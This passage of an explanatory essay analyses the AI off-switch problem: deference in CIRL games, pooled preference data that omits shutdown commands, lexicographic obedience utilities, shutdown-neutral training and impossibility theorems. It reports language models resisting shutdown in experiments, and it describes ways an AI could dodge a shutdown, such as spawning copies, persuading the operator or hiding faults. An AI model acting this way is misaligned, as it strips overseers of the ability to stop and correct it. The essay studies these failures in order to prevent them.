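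Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot considers both a positive and a negative $U$ possible. This advantage requires the human's decision to depend on $U$. If the off switch were triggered at random, for example by lightning, waiting could never beat the better of the other two options.

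People also make mistakes, and the paper gives the example of an autonomous car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. To model errors, the researchers use the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry model, so the human errs most often when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of $U$ is normally distributed with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, its incentive to wait is

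$$\Delta = s^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\, P(C).$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is the value of the information in her choice, and the second is the utility her interventions would lose if they were unrelated to $U$. The robot waits when $\Delta$ is positive.

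In the paper's calculations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched what the evidence justified, so a developer can't simply make it as unsure as possible. More uncertainty made the robot defer to the human more readily but lowered the value it produced, especially when it had many actions to choose from.

### When deferring is the best choice

In the original off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restated it as a game in which chance first draws the utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that this version treats an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and that the robot never learns her preferences.

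*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) introduced a version of the problem in which the human starts by sending the assistant a set of comparisons. The assistant uses them to compute a probability distribution over her possible utility functions. It then compares a new act $x$ with her existing plan $o$. It can carry out $x$ at once, leave $o$ in place, or defer, in which case she chooses between the two and may make an error.

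Their Proposition 1 gives the conditions under which deferring is best. The table applies it to the refund example for two operators, one who never decides wrongly and one who does so in 10% of cases.

| Assistant's estimate | Operator makes no errors | Operator errs in 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Refund certainly worth 2 | Acting 2, deferring 2 | Acting 2, deferring 1.8 |
| 80% chance of 2, 20% chance of −3 | Acting 1, deferring 1.6 | Acting 1, deferring 1.38 |

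- **Certain assistant, no human errors.** The operator makes the choice that the assistant would have made. Deferring ties with the best alternative.
- **Certain assistant, some human errors.** Her decision can't tell the assistant anything, and it is sometimes wrong. Deferring is never the best choice.
- **Uncertain assistant, no human errors.** She picks the better act in every case, while the assistant can only pick the act that is better on average. Deferring is always optimal.
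- **Uncertain assistant, some human errors.** The answer depends on whether her information is worth more than her errors cost. In the example, the assistant should defer as long as she errs in fewer than 27% of cases.

Benavoli and colleagues add that an assistant that is certain of its estimate does not defer to an error-prone human, whether or not the estimate is correct. They also consider a human for whom answering questions is a burden. An assistant that is certain then never defers, even if she makes no errors, because asking would burden her for an answer it could already predict.

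### The simulation

To check the proposition with working software, Benavoli and colleagues sampled 1,000 utility functions from a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. For each one they generated 30 noisy comparisons and let a simulated assistant choose between acting, doing nothing and deferring. They computed the assistant's distribution over utilities in four ways:

- a single best estimate, which they compare to a neural network trained with a penalty on large values;
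- the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on that estimate;
- expectation propagation, a normal distribution fitted by matching averages and spreads;
- sampling from the skewed distribution itself, the slowest of the four.

The assistant with a single estimate never deferred to the human. The other three made similar decisions, and the sampling method came closest to the optimal ones. Even a rough measure of uncertainty was therefore much better than none. This matters in practice because an ordinary reward model gives each answer one score, with no measure of how far off it might be.

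The simulation favoured the assistant, though. The sampled utilities and the errors both had the form that the assistant's model assumed, and no fact outside the model affected anyone's preferences. The simulation therefore tested whether an assistant with the right model and little data would defer, and did not cover the case where the model lacks a variable.

### More data, same missing command

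Collecting more comparisons reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it doesn't recover a variable that nobody recorded. The following calculation, which is not in any of these papers, applies the formula of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues to the choice between staying on and switching off. It assumes that operators gave a shutdown command in 10% of the same-task comparisons and always preferred to be obeyed, but that the dataset omits the commands.

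With 10,000 comparisons, the learned utility of switching off is 2.20 lower than that of staying on, with a standard error of 0.03. According to the fitted model, the operator prefers the system to stay on and picks the wrong option 10% of the time. The information in her choice then adds $0.03^2 \times 0.09$, or about 0.0001, to expected utility, and her apparent errors reduce it by $2.20 \times 0.1 = 0.22$.

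| Pooled comparisons | Standard error of the gap | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.05 | −0.19 |
| 100 | 0.33 | −0.22 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | −0.22 |

The assistant stays on without asking in every row, and more data make the case against asking slightly stronger. When the operator wants it off, it is confidently wrong. The standard error correctly measures how precisely the data determine the average preference, but her preference in that case differs from the average.

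If the assistant hears her command but can only treat it as one more choice between on and off, the command barely changes the estimate. The gap moves from −2.197 to −2.196, and she would have to repeat the command 8,000 times to bring it to zero.

Checking the model's predictions wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the model predicts that she will choose "off" 10% of the time, and she does. The developer could exaggerate the assistant's uncertainty, but the standard error would have to rise from 0.03 to about 2.1 before deferring became the better choice. With that much uncertainty about every comparison, the assistant would also ask whether a refund is better than a refusal, which is already clear from the data.

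Simulations in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) show how a robot defers less as it learns. The robot received orders from an error-prone human, estimated her preferences from them and then chose its own action. At first it mostly obeyed. As its estimate improved, it earned more reward than a robot that always obeyed, and in the end it followed only the optimal orders. This is the intended behaviour if the robot's model is right. A robot with a pooled utility function would also become less obedient, but it would use the wrong standard to decide which orders are mistakes.

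### How a rational operator comes to look error-prone

The calculation depends on treating 10% of the operator's choices as errors, although she made none. Benavoli and colleagues describe a similar misreading in their Lemma 4, which concerns a rational person with two utility functions, such as one for customer satisfaction and one for the company's costs. If one option is better on the first function and another is better on the second, this person may be unable to rank them, but most preference datasets require a choice.

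The lemma assumes that she then weighs the two utilities, with a weight that varies somewhat from one decision to the next. Let $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ be the differences between options A and B on the two utilities, $t$ the average weight on the first, and $k$ a number that is larger when the weight is steadier. For large $k$, the probability that she picks A is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t\,\delta_1 + (1-t)\,\delta_2}{\tau\,|\delta_1 - \delta_2|}\right), \qquad \tau = \sqrt{\frac{t(1-t)}{k}}.$$

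With the invented values $t = 0.4$ and $k = 24$, she picks a refund over a return about 75% of the time if the refund is 2 units better for the customer and 1 unit worse for the company. If it is 2 units better for the customer and 1 unit better for the company, she almost always picks it. An assistant that assumes a single utility function models her as making errors, so by Proposition 1 it never defers to her if it has no uncertainty of its own.

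Benavoli and colleagues don't apply the lemma to missing context, but leaving out the shutdown command has much the same effect. The operator has one utility function for each command, and the two differ on whether the system should be on or off but not on refunds and refusals. In both situations, a rational person's choices seem to contain errors exactly where her two utility functions differ.

If an operator never makes mistakes, deferring to her is at least as good as acting. Pooling the data makes the assistant treat her as someone who does make mistakes, in which case deferring may be worse than acting. As the dataset grows, the assistant approaches the case in which deferring is never optimal. The developer can't avoid this by fitting a model that allows for no errors, because such a model can't reproduce the contradictory choices in the pooled data.

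The remedy is different, however. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people with two competing utilities answer that they cannot compare the options, and they prove that deferring to a rational person is then never a dominated choice. An operator who has just given a command can compare on and off, so she has no reason to give that answer.

### Uncertainty about the wrong thing

Even an assistant that is very unsure of some things may ignore a shutdown command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2018) shows this with a small game in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a human and a robot share a reward function that only the human knows. The robot can take a safe route worth 1 or a risky route worth $2 - 52\theta$ to the human. The unknown parameter $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky route is worth either 2 or −50.

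In 10% of cases, a programming error turns the minus sign into a plus. The faulty robot then computes a value of 2 or 54 for the risky route, both better than the safe route. It is still unsure about $\theta$, but no value of $\theta$ would change its decision, so the human's orders can't change it either. Carey adds a shutdown button partway along the risky route. Shutting down is worth 0, so the faulty robot carries on when told to stop. The human loses 2.5 units on average from the 5% of cases in which the robot is faulty and $\theta$ is 1, which is more than she can gain from the other cases, whatever orders she gives.

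The theorem of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues doesn't apply here because it assumes the robot's probabilities are correct. They listed the effects of a wrong model as future work. *The Veto Variable* (2026) still lists calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational human as conditions for deference, and cites Carey on how easily a wrong prior can prevent deference.

Omitting the command produces a similar fault without any programming error. The assistant may consider a wide range of utility functions, but each ranks on and off the same way under both commands. The assistant is uncertain about the size of a preference it treats as fixed, when the operator's preference changes with the command.

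Good engineering might catch a sign error like the one in Carey's robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a more ordinary problem in a footnote. A robot that knows the human's utility function exactly may still lack a key fact that she has, and do something she knows to be disastrous. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) studies private information in general and finds that an AI system can have reason to avoid shutdown even if the human is rational and both want the same outcome. Giving either of them more information can make the system defer more or less. Benavoli and colleagues accept that differing beliefs about the state of the world also undermine their guarantee.

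The reason for a shutdown matters too. In the off-switch game, the human switches the robot off because the proposed action is bad. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an online essay, extends the game to 100 rounds. If the human says "off" in the first round, the robot learns that this action is bad but may have another to propose, so it does best to skip the round and stay on. The essay restores obedience by letting the human also answer "wait", so that "off" means no other action is worth trying. This doesn't help an operator who wants the assistant off for an unrelated reason, such as a software update.

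### Allowing for a missing variable

Defenders of the approach can reply that these failures come from overly simple models, not from relying on uncertainty. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacked some of the features people care about obeyed less than it should, while irrelevant extra features made it obey more. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* argues that a human's irrationality is mostly not a problem if the robot knows how she is irrational, and that the real danger is a wrong model of her. In the discussion, one proposed answer is for the robot to keep several models of the human.

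For shutdown, this would mean giving some probability to the possibility that an unrecorded fact reverses the operator's preference. In the earlier example, if the 10% of choices for "off" are errors, deferring loses 0.22 relative to staying on. Suppose instead that those choices reflect an unrecorded fact, that the operator makes no errors, and that the shutdown margin is 3. Deferring then gains $0.1 \times 3 = 0.3$. The assistant should therefore defer if it gives the unrecorded fact a probability above 42%. With a margin of 10, the threshold falls to 18%.

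So the reply is correct in principle, and the same 10,000 comparisons can support deference under a richer model. But the comparisons don't determine the probability or the margin. Unless repeated comparisons or session records help distinguish the explanations, the result depends on what the developer assumed beforehand.

Deference is harder to justify when shutdown commands are rare. If only 1% of the comparisons come from shutdown sessions, the required probability rises to about 60% for a margin of 3. Even if the assistant were certain that an unrecorded fact was responsible, asking would gain only 0.03 per decision, because it would interrupt the operator about a hundred times for each occasion when she wants it off. If the burden of answering is greater than that gain, the assistant does better by not asking.

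Milli and colleagues also propose that the robot look for signs of a missing feature. If it estimates the operator's preferences by maximum likelihood, it should obey nearly all first orders, so early disobedience suggests that its model is wrong. This check wouldn't reveal that the model omits the shutdown command, because a fixed preference can explain any single order to switch off or stay on, and fails only once the operator has given both.

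In another of their proposals, as Carey describes it, the robot follows orders for a trial period and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. If shutdown orders are rare, this trial, like a test of overall accuracy, would pass a model that always predicts "stay on". Carey also gives a case that no such trial would catch, in which the robot's model merges two actions into one. The robot predicts the human's choice perfectly but then always carries out the worse of the two actions, so if the better one was shutting down, it never obeys that order.

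Carey objects more generally that the robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Developers therefore have to use approximations, any of which can leave something out. This objection is weaker for the shutdown command than for unknown context, because the developer already knows which variable to include.

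A system can defer to the human without being uncertain. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, a system learns from its rewards when to act and when to ask. It doesn't need calibrated probabilities, but its rewards must be right in the sessions where the operator wants it off. A developer could also build in the assumption that old records are error-prone but a live shutdown command is always correct. The assistant would then defer even with a pooled utility function.

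## Fixing the priority of the shutdown command by design

A developer whose dataset lacks the shutdown commands can write the shutdown part of the utility by hand and learn only the task utility from preference data, as Benavoli and colleagues suggest. The program then adds a fixed shutdown margin to every act that obeys the command, whatever the old records contain. The complaint figures below are calculations from their definitions, not results from their paper.

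### A margin set by hand

A margin of 3 is enough for one complaint, since a refund is worth only 2 more than a refusal. If two complaints are waiting, staying on could turn two refusals into two refunds. That gain of 4 exceeds the margin, so the assistant would block the shutdown.

A larger margin only postpones the problem. Suppose each task can add at most 1 to the utility and the margin is 10. Ten tasks equal the margin and eleven outweigh it. A margin of 1,000 fails at 1,001 tasks, which a busy customer-service system might handle in a day. If the assistant weighs up $k$ tasks at once and each can gain up to $d$ from staying on, obedience is safe only when

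$$\gamma > k\,d.$$

Benavoli and colleagues point out that $k$ can be arbitrarily large, so no fixed margin is enough for every workload. A margin of 3 would be enough if a developer made the assistant plan one complaint at a time, but that would rule out work that requires planning several tasks together.

An infinite margin removes the limit on $k$, but under a shutdown command it also removes the assistant's reason to prefer a refund to a refusal. A refusal with the assistant off has a utility of $\infty + 0$, and a refund with it off has $\infty + 2$. Both are infinite, so the assistant would always obey the command but handle complaints at random. Benavoli and colleagues think this explains why it is hard to design a useful system that people can also shut down.

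Very large finite margins can fail in the same way. Computers often store numbers in a 32-bit format with about seven significant digits. Near 100 million, this format can represent only numbers that are 8 apart, so adding 2 for a refund leaves the total unchanged.

### Two numbers instead of a sum

Benavoli and colleagues solve this by keeping obedience and the task apart. A lexicographic utility is an ordered list of utilities in which a later one counts only when all earlier ones are equal, much as a dictionary looks at the second letter of two words only if the first letters match. Their version has two entries:

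$$U([a, x] \mid a^*) = \big(\,1 \text{ if } a = a^* \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\;\; v(x)\,\big).$$

Proposition 7 states that this list ranks acts in the same order as the sum with a sufficiently large margin. The paper gives no proof, but the argument is short. If the margin exceeds $d$, every obedient act scores higher than every disobedient one. When two acts are both obedient or both disobedient, the margin cancels and the task utility determines their order.

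Suppose the assistant can choose between four acts:

| Act | Command to stay on | Command to shut down |
|---|---|---|
| Refund, assistant on | (1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| Refusal, assistant on | (1, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Return, assistant off | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Refusal, assistant off | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |

When told to stay on, the assistant uses the first number to rule out both acts that switch it off, then uses the second to choose the refund over the refusal. When told to shut down, it uses the first number to rule out both acts that leave it on, including the refund. It then asks for the product back and switches off, because the second number is 1 for that act and 0 for the other remaining act.

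With a thousand complaints waiting, the refund row would contain (0, 2,000) under a shutdown command, which would still rank below (1, 1). Such preferences are called non-Archimedean. With ordinary numbers, enough copies of a small gain eventually exceed any larger gain, but here no number of refunds can outweigh obeying one shutdown command.

### Human error in the task layer

Benavoli and colleagues allow the operator to make mistakes, but they add the random error only to the second number. They argue that the choice between on and off is simple enough for a fallible person to get right. Their results on deference then apply to the task. An assistant that is unsure whether the operator wants a refund or a return may leave that choice to her, but it never has to guess whether she meant her command.

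The model needs this assumption for another reason. Suppose each act's first number had its own normally distributed error, so that two obedient acts came out at 1.03 and 0.98. The first numbers would almost never be equal, so the task utility would almost never affect the choice. An operator's choice between a refund and a refusal would then look random. A neural network that learned the first number would cause the same problem, because it might give one obedient act 0.9998 and another 0.9997. The developer therefore has to compute the first number by a rule or round it to 0 or 1.

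Operators sometimes press the wrong button or type a command into the wrong window. A mistaken command has the same absolute priority as an intended one. An accidental shutdown is often easy to reverse, but an accidental command to stay on may not be.

### What the assistant still has to get right

A hand-written rule works only if the command is correctly identified. Suppose the software that reads the operator's messages mistakes 1% of shutdown commands for commands to stay on. In those cases, the rule gives staying on a 1 and switching off a 0, and no task result can change the assistant's choice. The developer has to test this software with unfamiliar wordings, just as they would test a reward model that reads the command.

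The rule also needs a definition of "off". Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, count a system as shut down only if any subagents it has created have stopped too. In their running example, a chatbot whose goal is to keep people talking might respond to a request to stop by opening a new chat window and continuing there. If the first number depends only on whether the original program has stopped, an assistant could start a copy of itself and still score 1.

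The formula also gives a refund its full task utility of 2 even if the assistant switches off before completing it. A developer can correct this by counting only completed tasks, but then "finish ten refunds and switch off" scores (1, 20), while "switch off now" scores (1, 0). The assistant ends up off in both cases, so it would finish the refunds first. To prevent this, only acts that switch it off within a fixed time should count as obedient.

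In the game that Benavoli and colleagues analyse, the operator gives her command before the assistant acts, but a real assistant may be able to influence what she says. The first number is 1 for obeying any command. If the assistant uses the formula to compare commands, obeying a command to stay on might be worth (1, 20) and obeying a command to shut down only (1, 2). The assistant would then gain by talking her out of the shutdown, or by hiding a fault that would make her order one.

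### What the learned part can bring back

The task utility still comes from preference data, which may include preferences about shutdown. If 99% of same-task comparisons come from sessions with a command to stay on, the pooled utility of staying on is 4.60 higher than that of switching off. Suppose the developer uses the whole pooled utility as the task utility and adds a margin of 3 for obedience. Under a shutdown command, staying on still has a utility 1.60 higher than switching off, even if it doesn't help the customer.

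With a lexicographic utility, the leftover preference can't reverse a choice between an obedient act and a disobedient one, but it still counts when the first numbers are equal. The assistant might choose the slowest of several permitted ways of shutting down, and it would have one more reason to avoid receiving the command.

The developer can keep shutdown preferences out of the task utility by learning that utility only from comparisons between outcomes where the system is in the same state, on or off, so that any preference for either state cancels. These comparisons still give a misleading average if the operator's task preferences change with the command. Setting the command's priority by hand therefore makes up for missing command data in the shutdown part of the utility, but not in the task part.

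### Small probabilities

So far we have assumed that the assistant knows for certain whether each act leaves it on or off. If it doesn't, the natural extension is to first compare each act's probability of obeying the command, and to compare expected task utilities only if those probabilities are equal. The probabilities are hardly ever equal, and even a tiny difference between them outweighs any gain in expected task utility.

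Suppose the operator tells the assistant to stay on. The risk of a crash that switches it off is 0.001% if it handles complaints and 0.0009% if it sits idle. Sitting idle gives it a higher probability of obeying, so it ignores its customers. If it could spend money, it would buy backup power before paying any refunds. A command to stay on would in effect make self-protection its highest priority. But with a fixed margin of 10, the same difference in risk is worth only 0.00001 units, and one refund easily outweighs it.

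Benavoli and colleagues describe this problem for the rule "do not kill". Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that follows the rule strictly might refuse to drive to fetch a coffee.

A developer could count an act as obedient if the assistant has at least a 99.99% chance of obeying. The task utility would then matter again, but the assistant could accept a 0.01% risk of disobedience in every decision to get a better result. If it took that risk in 10,000 decisions, the chance of at least one failure would be 63%. Choosing the threshold therefore involves the compromise between safety and usefulness that the lexicographic utility was meant to avoid.

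### Whether shutdown is a special case

Benavoli and colleagues reply that shutdown is easier to handle than most moral rules. What counts as "harmless" or "honest" depends on the situation, while "shut down when told" is relatively clear, and a developer can model its consequences in advance. When someone switches off an aeroplane's autopilot, a qualified pilot takes over, and a system without a human operator can enter a fail-safe state. If the surrounding infrastructure can handle a shutdown at any moment, giving the command absolute priority has few drawbacks.

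This is a good answer to the worry about unfinished tasks. It is less convincing for a command to stay on, where small risks of an accidental shutdown could still dominate everything else, and it doesn't stop the assistant from influencing the operator. Carey and Everitt state what a system needs besides obedience:

- **Obedience.** If the human requests a shutdown, the system and its subagents shut down with certainty.
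- **Vigilance.** The human requests a shutdown whenever she would expect continuing to be worse than stopping, given what she knows.
- **Caution.** Shutting down has an expected utility of at least zero for the human.

They prove that a system has non-negative expected utility for the human if it is obedient and cautious and ensures that she is vigilant. Whenever continuing looks worse than stopping, she asks the system to stop and it does. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. Overall, she therefore does at least as well as she would if the system always shut down, which would give her an expected utility of at least zero because the system is cautious.

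The pilot and the fail-safe state provide caution. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that even a vigilant human would never switch it off. The lexicographic utility provides obedience, as long as the assistant interprets the command and the definition of "off" correctly. It does not provide vigilance, because an assistant that deceives its operator and then obeys the command she gives still scores 1.

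Benavoli and colleagues leave how to build a lexicographic utility into a real system for future work. The closest existing test stated the priority in the prompt. As Thorstad reports, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 language models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all released in 2025, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Asking the models to comply lowered this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt gave shutdown priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted in 2% of runs.

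A clear instruction therefore comes close to the intended behaviour, but under a true lexicographic priority the figure would be zero. Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking a developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) above a user's messages. But they also note that, in the same experiment, moving the instruction to allow shutdown from the user's message to the system prompt made most models more likely to resist.

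### Agents without preferences over trajectory length

A different approach is to make a system indifferent, in a specific sense, to when it stops. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) train agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is the whole sequence of events until shutdown. The agent should pick the best trajectory of a given length but choose at random between different lengths. The researchers treat this random choice as having no preference.

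An earlier theorem by Thornley, one of the researchers, shows that under further conditions such an agent prefers option X to option Y when

$$\sum_l u(X \mid l) > \sum_l u(Y \mid l),$$

where $u(X \mid l)$ is the expected utility of X if the agent runs for a time $l$, and both options make the same lengths possible. The probabilities of the lengths don't appear in the formula. Suppose the complaint assistant could spend an hour disabling its off switch or start on the complaints at once. For any given running time, starting at once gets more complaints done. Disabling the switch would make long running times more likely, but this doesn't count in its favour, so the assistant leaves the switch alone.

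The training method places an agent in the same small gridworld 32 times in a row. The agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In run $i$, a coin of value $c$ earns

$$\lambda^{\,n - (i-1)/k}\;\frac{c}{m},$$

where $n$ is how often the agent has already chosen the current length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant below 1. Dividing by $m$ makes the best short run worth as much as the best long run. The other factor penalises repetition. With $\lambda = 0.9$ and two lengths, an agent that has chosen the long run nine times earns at most 0.62 for a tenth long run and 1.61 for a short one. It can't remember its earlier choices, so the best it can do is choose each length half of the time.

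Cullen and colleagues published their results in April 2026. "Usefulness" is the share of the available coins that the agent collects, given the length it chose. "Neutrality" is 0 if the agent always chooses the same length and 1 if it chooses each of two lengths equally often. PPO and A2C are common reinforcement learning algorithms. Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, answered multiple-choice questions about gridworlds.

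| Agent | Reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Standard | 0.667 | 0.000 |
| PPO | New | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C | Standard | 0.635 | 0.000 |
| A2C | New | 0.742 | 0.769 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Standard | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | New | 1.000 | 0.966 |

All the tests used gridworlds or questions that the agents had not seen in training. The researchers suspect that random choice also reduced overfitting, which would explain why the PPO and A2C agents became more useful.

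The language model also received 100 prompts in which it could influence a human overseer to get a higher reward. The standard version did so in 91% of cases and the new version in 47%. Because 47% is close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random, the result is consistent with an agent that has learned to choose lengths at random and is no evidence that it values oversight.

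Thorstad objects that neutrality makes agents less useful in the ordinary sense. If a short run yields 2 coins and a long one 4, a standard agent collects 4 and a neutral agent 3 on average. If the long run yields 100, the averages are 100 and 51. The measure of usefulness in the table does not capture this loss because it compares each run only with others of the same length. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge the difference and cite Thornley's argument that agents following the formula above would also be useful in the ordinary sense, but they have not yet tested it.

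This approach could suit a developer who can't repair the data, since it doesn't require recorded shutdown commands. The length of a run is easy to observe, so the training signal is accurate even if the learned task utility is wrong. But neutrality only means that the agent doesn't resist being switched off. If the operator relies on the agent to switch itself off when told, an agent that is only neutral could comply just about half the time.

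### Separate objectives with a limit on the task reward

A fixed margin can fail because task utilities can add up without limit, so a developer can also fix the problem by limiting their total. If $V \ge 0$ is the total task utility, then $V/(1+V)$ is always below 1, so a margin of 1 outweighs any number of tasks. A thousand refunds would count as 0.9995. The resulting single number ranks acts with known results exactly as the lexicographic utility does, but a tiny difference in the probability of obeying no longer outweighs every difference in task utility. The drawback is that the assistant hardly distinguishes between 1,000 refunds and 2,000, which differ by only 0.00025.

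Nayebi, in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, builds on a limited task reward. The design has five separate objectives, in order of priority:

1. Wait for the human's approval before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Make only true statements.
4. Avoid side effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task, for a reward between $-B$ and $B$.

Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum with large gaps between the weights $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_5$. One of the conditions is

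$$2\alpha_1 > 2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5.$$

The left side is the assistant's loss from acting without approval, because its score on the first objective falls from 1 to −1. The right side is the most it could gain on the third, fourth and fifth objectives together. With $B = 1$ and the invented weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1, the loss is 68 and the largest gain is 67.

Nayebi proves that, with such weights, the best policy in a one-round off-switch game is to wait for approval, leave the switch working and tell the truth. The proof doesn't assume that the assistant is uncertain or that the human is rational. Unlike the two-number utility of Benavoli and colleagues, the second and third objectives also discourage the assistant from influencing the command by lying or disabling the switch. The developer specifies obedience separately instead of leaving it to a learned score, so missing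 commands in the preference data can't weaken it. But the assistant has to ask before every action.

The guarantee for longer interactions is much more limited. Let $\rho$ be the discount factor, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. The theorem requires the safety margins between the objectives to exceed $2B_{\max}\,\rho/(1-\rho)$, where $B_{\max}$ is the sum of the first four weights plus $B\alpha_5$. Combining this with the conditions on the weights shows that $\rho$ has to be below 1/11, a calculation that is not in the paper. Later rewards would then count for so little that the theorem doesn't cover an assistant that plans ahead. Nayebi also says that the design is not a ready-made solution for current language models, because developers would still have to find ways to learn and measure each objective.

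### Conditional preferences and the impossibility results

These designs would be unnecessary if ordinary training taught systems to respect shutdown commands. Thornley's theorem about the shutdown button suggests that it won't. In an objection published in June 2026, Thorstad argues that the theorem describes only unconditional preferences, not those an agent has once someone has asked it to stop.

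He makes the argument precise by adding a step to Thornley's model in which a human may ask the agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button. One of Thornley's six assumptions is that the agent is indifferent between two histories that differ only in whether it manipulated the button. After a request, an agent that respects people's wishes would not be indifferent, because manipulating the button would mean ignoring the person who asked. The assumption therefore fails, so the theorem no longer applies to that agent.

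Thornley defends the assumption by arguing that it would be hard to train an agent to dislike manipulating its shutdown button. Thorstad answers that developers would need this training only if the agent otherwise tended to ignore requests to stop, and that this tendency has to be shown first.

Thorstad raises a similar objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that performs perfectly in training. In a new situation with one way to shut down and many ways to continue, most of these functions favour continuing. Thorstad replies that trained systems generalise from what they have learned, so a model that won't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one. But he accepts that training may include too few shutdown requests and that adding more would make systems safer.

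With a lexicographic utility, the developer builds in the conditional preference that Thorstad expects systems to learn. His expectation is more plausible for a language model that reads the request than for a utility function fitted without the commands. The sharp drop in resistance to shutdown after clear instructions supports his expectation.

Even a reliable conditional preference applies only once someone has made a request. A dog that drops food when asked may learn to eat where nobody is watching. Thorstad's definition of the shutdown problem requires that a system not try to prevent requests, but in his model the agent acts only after the human has had a chance to make one. The model therefore can't show whether an agent that obeys every request would also let people make requests.
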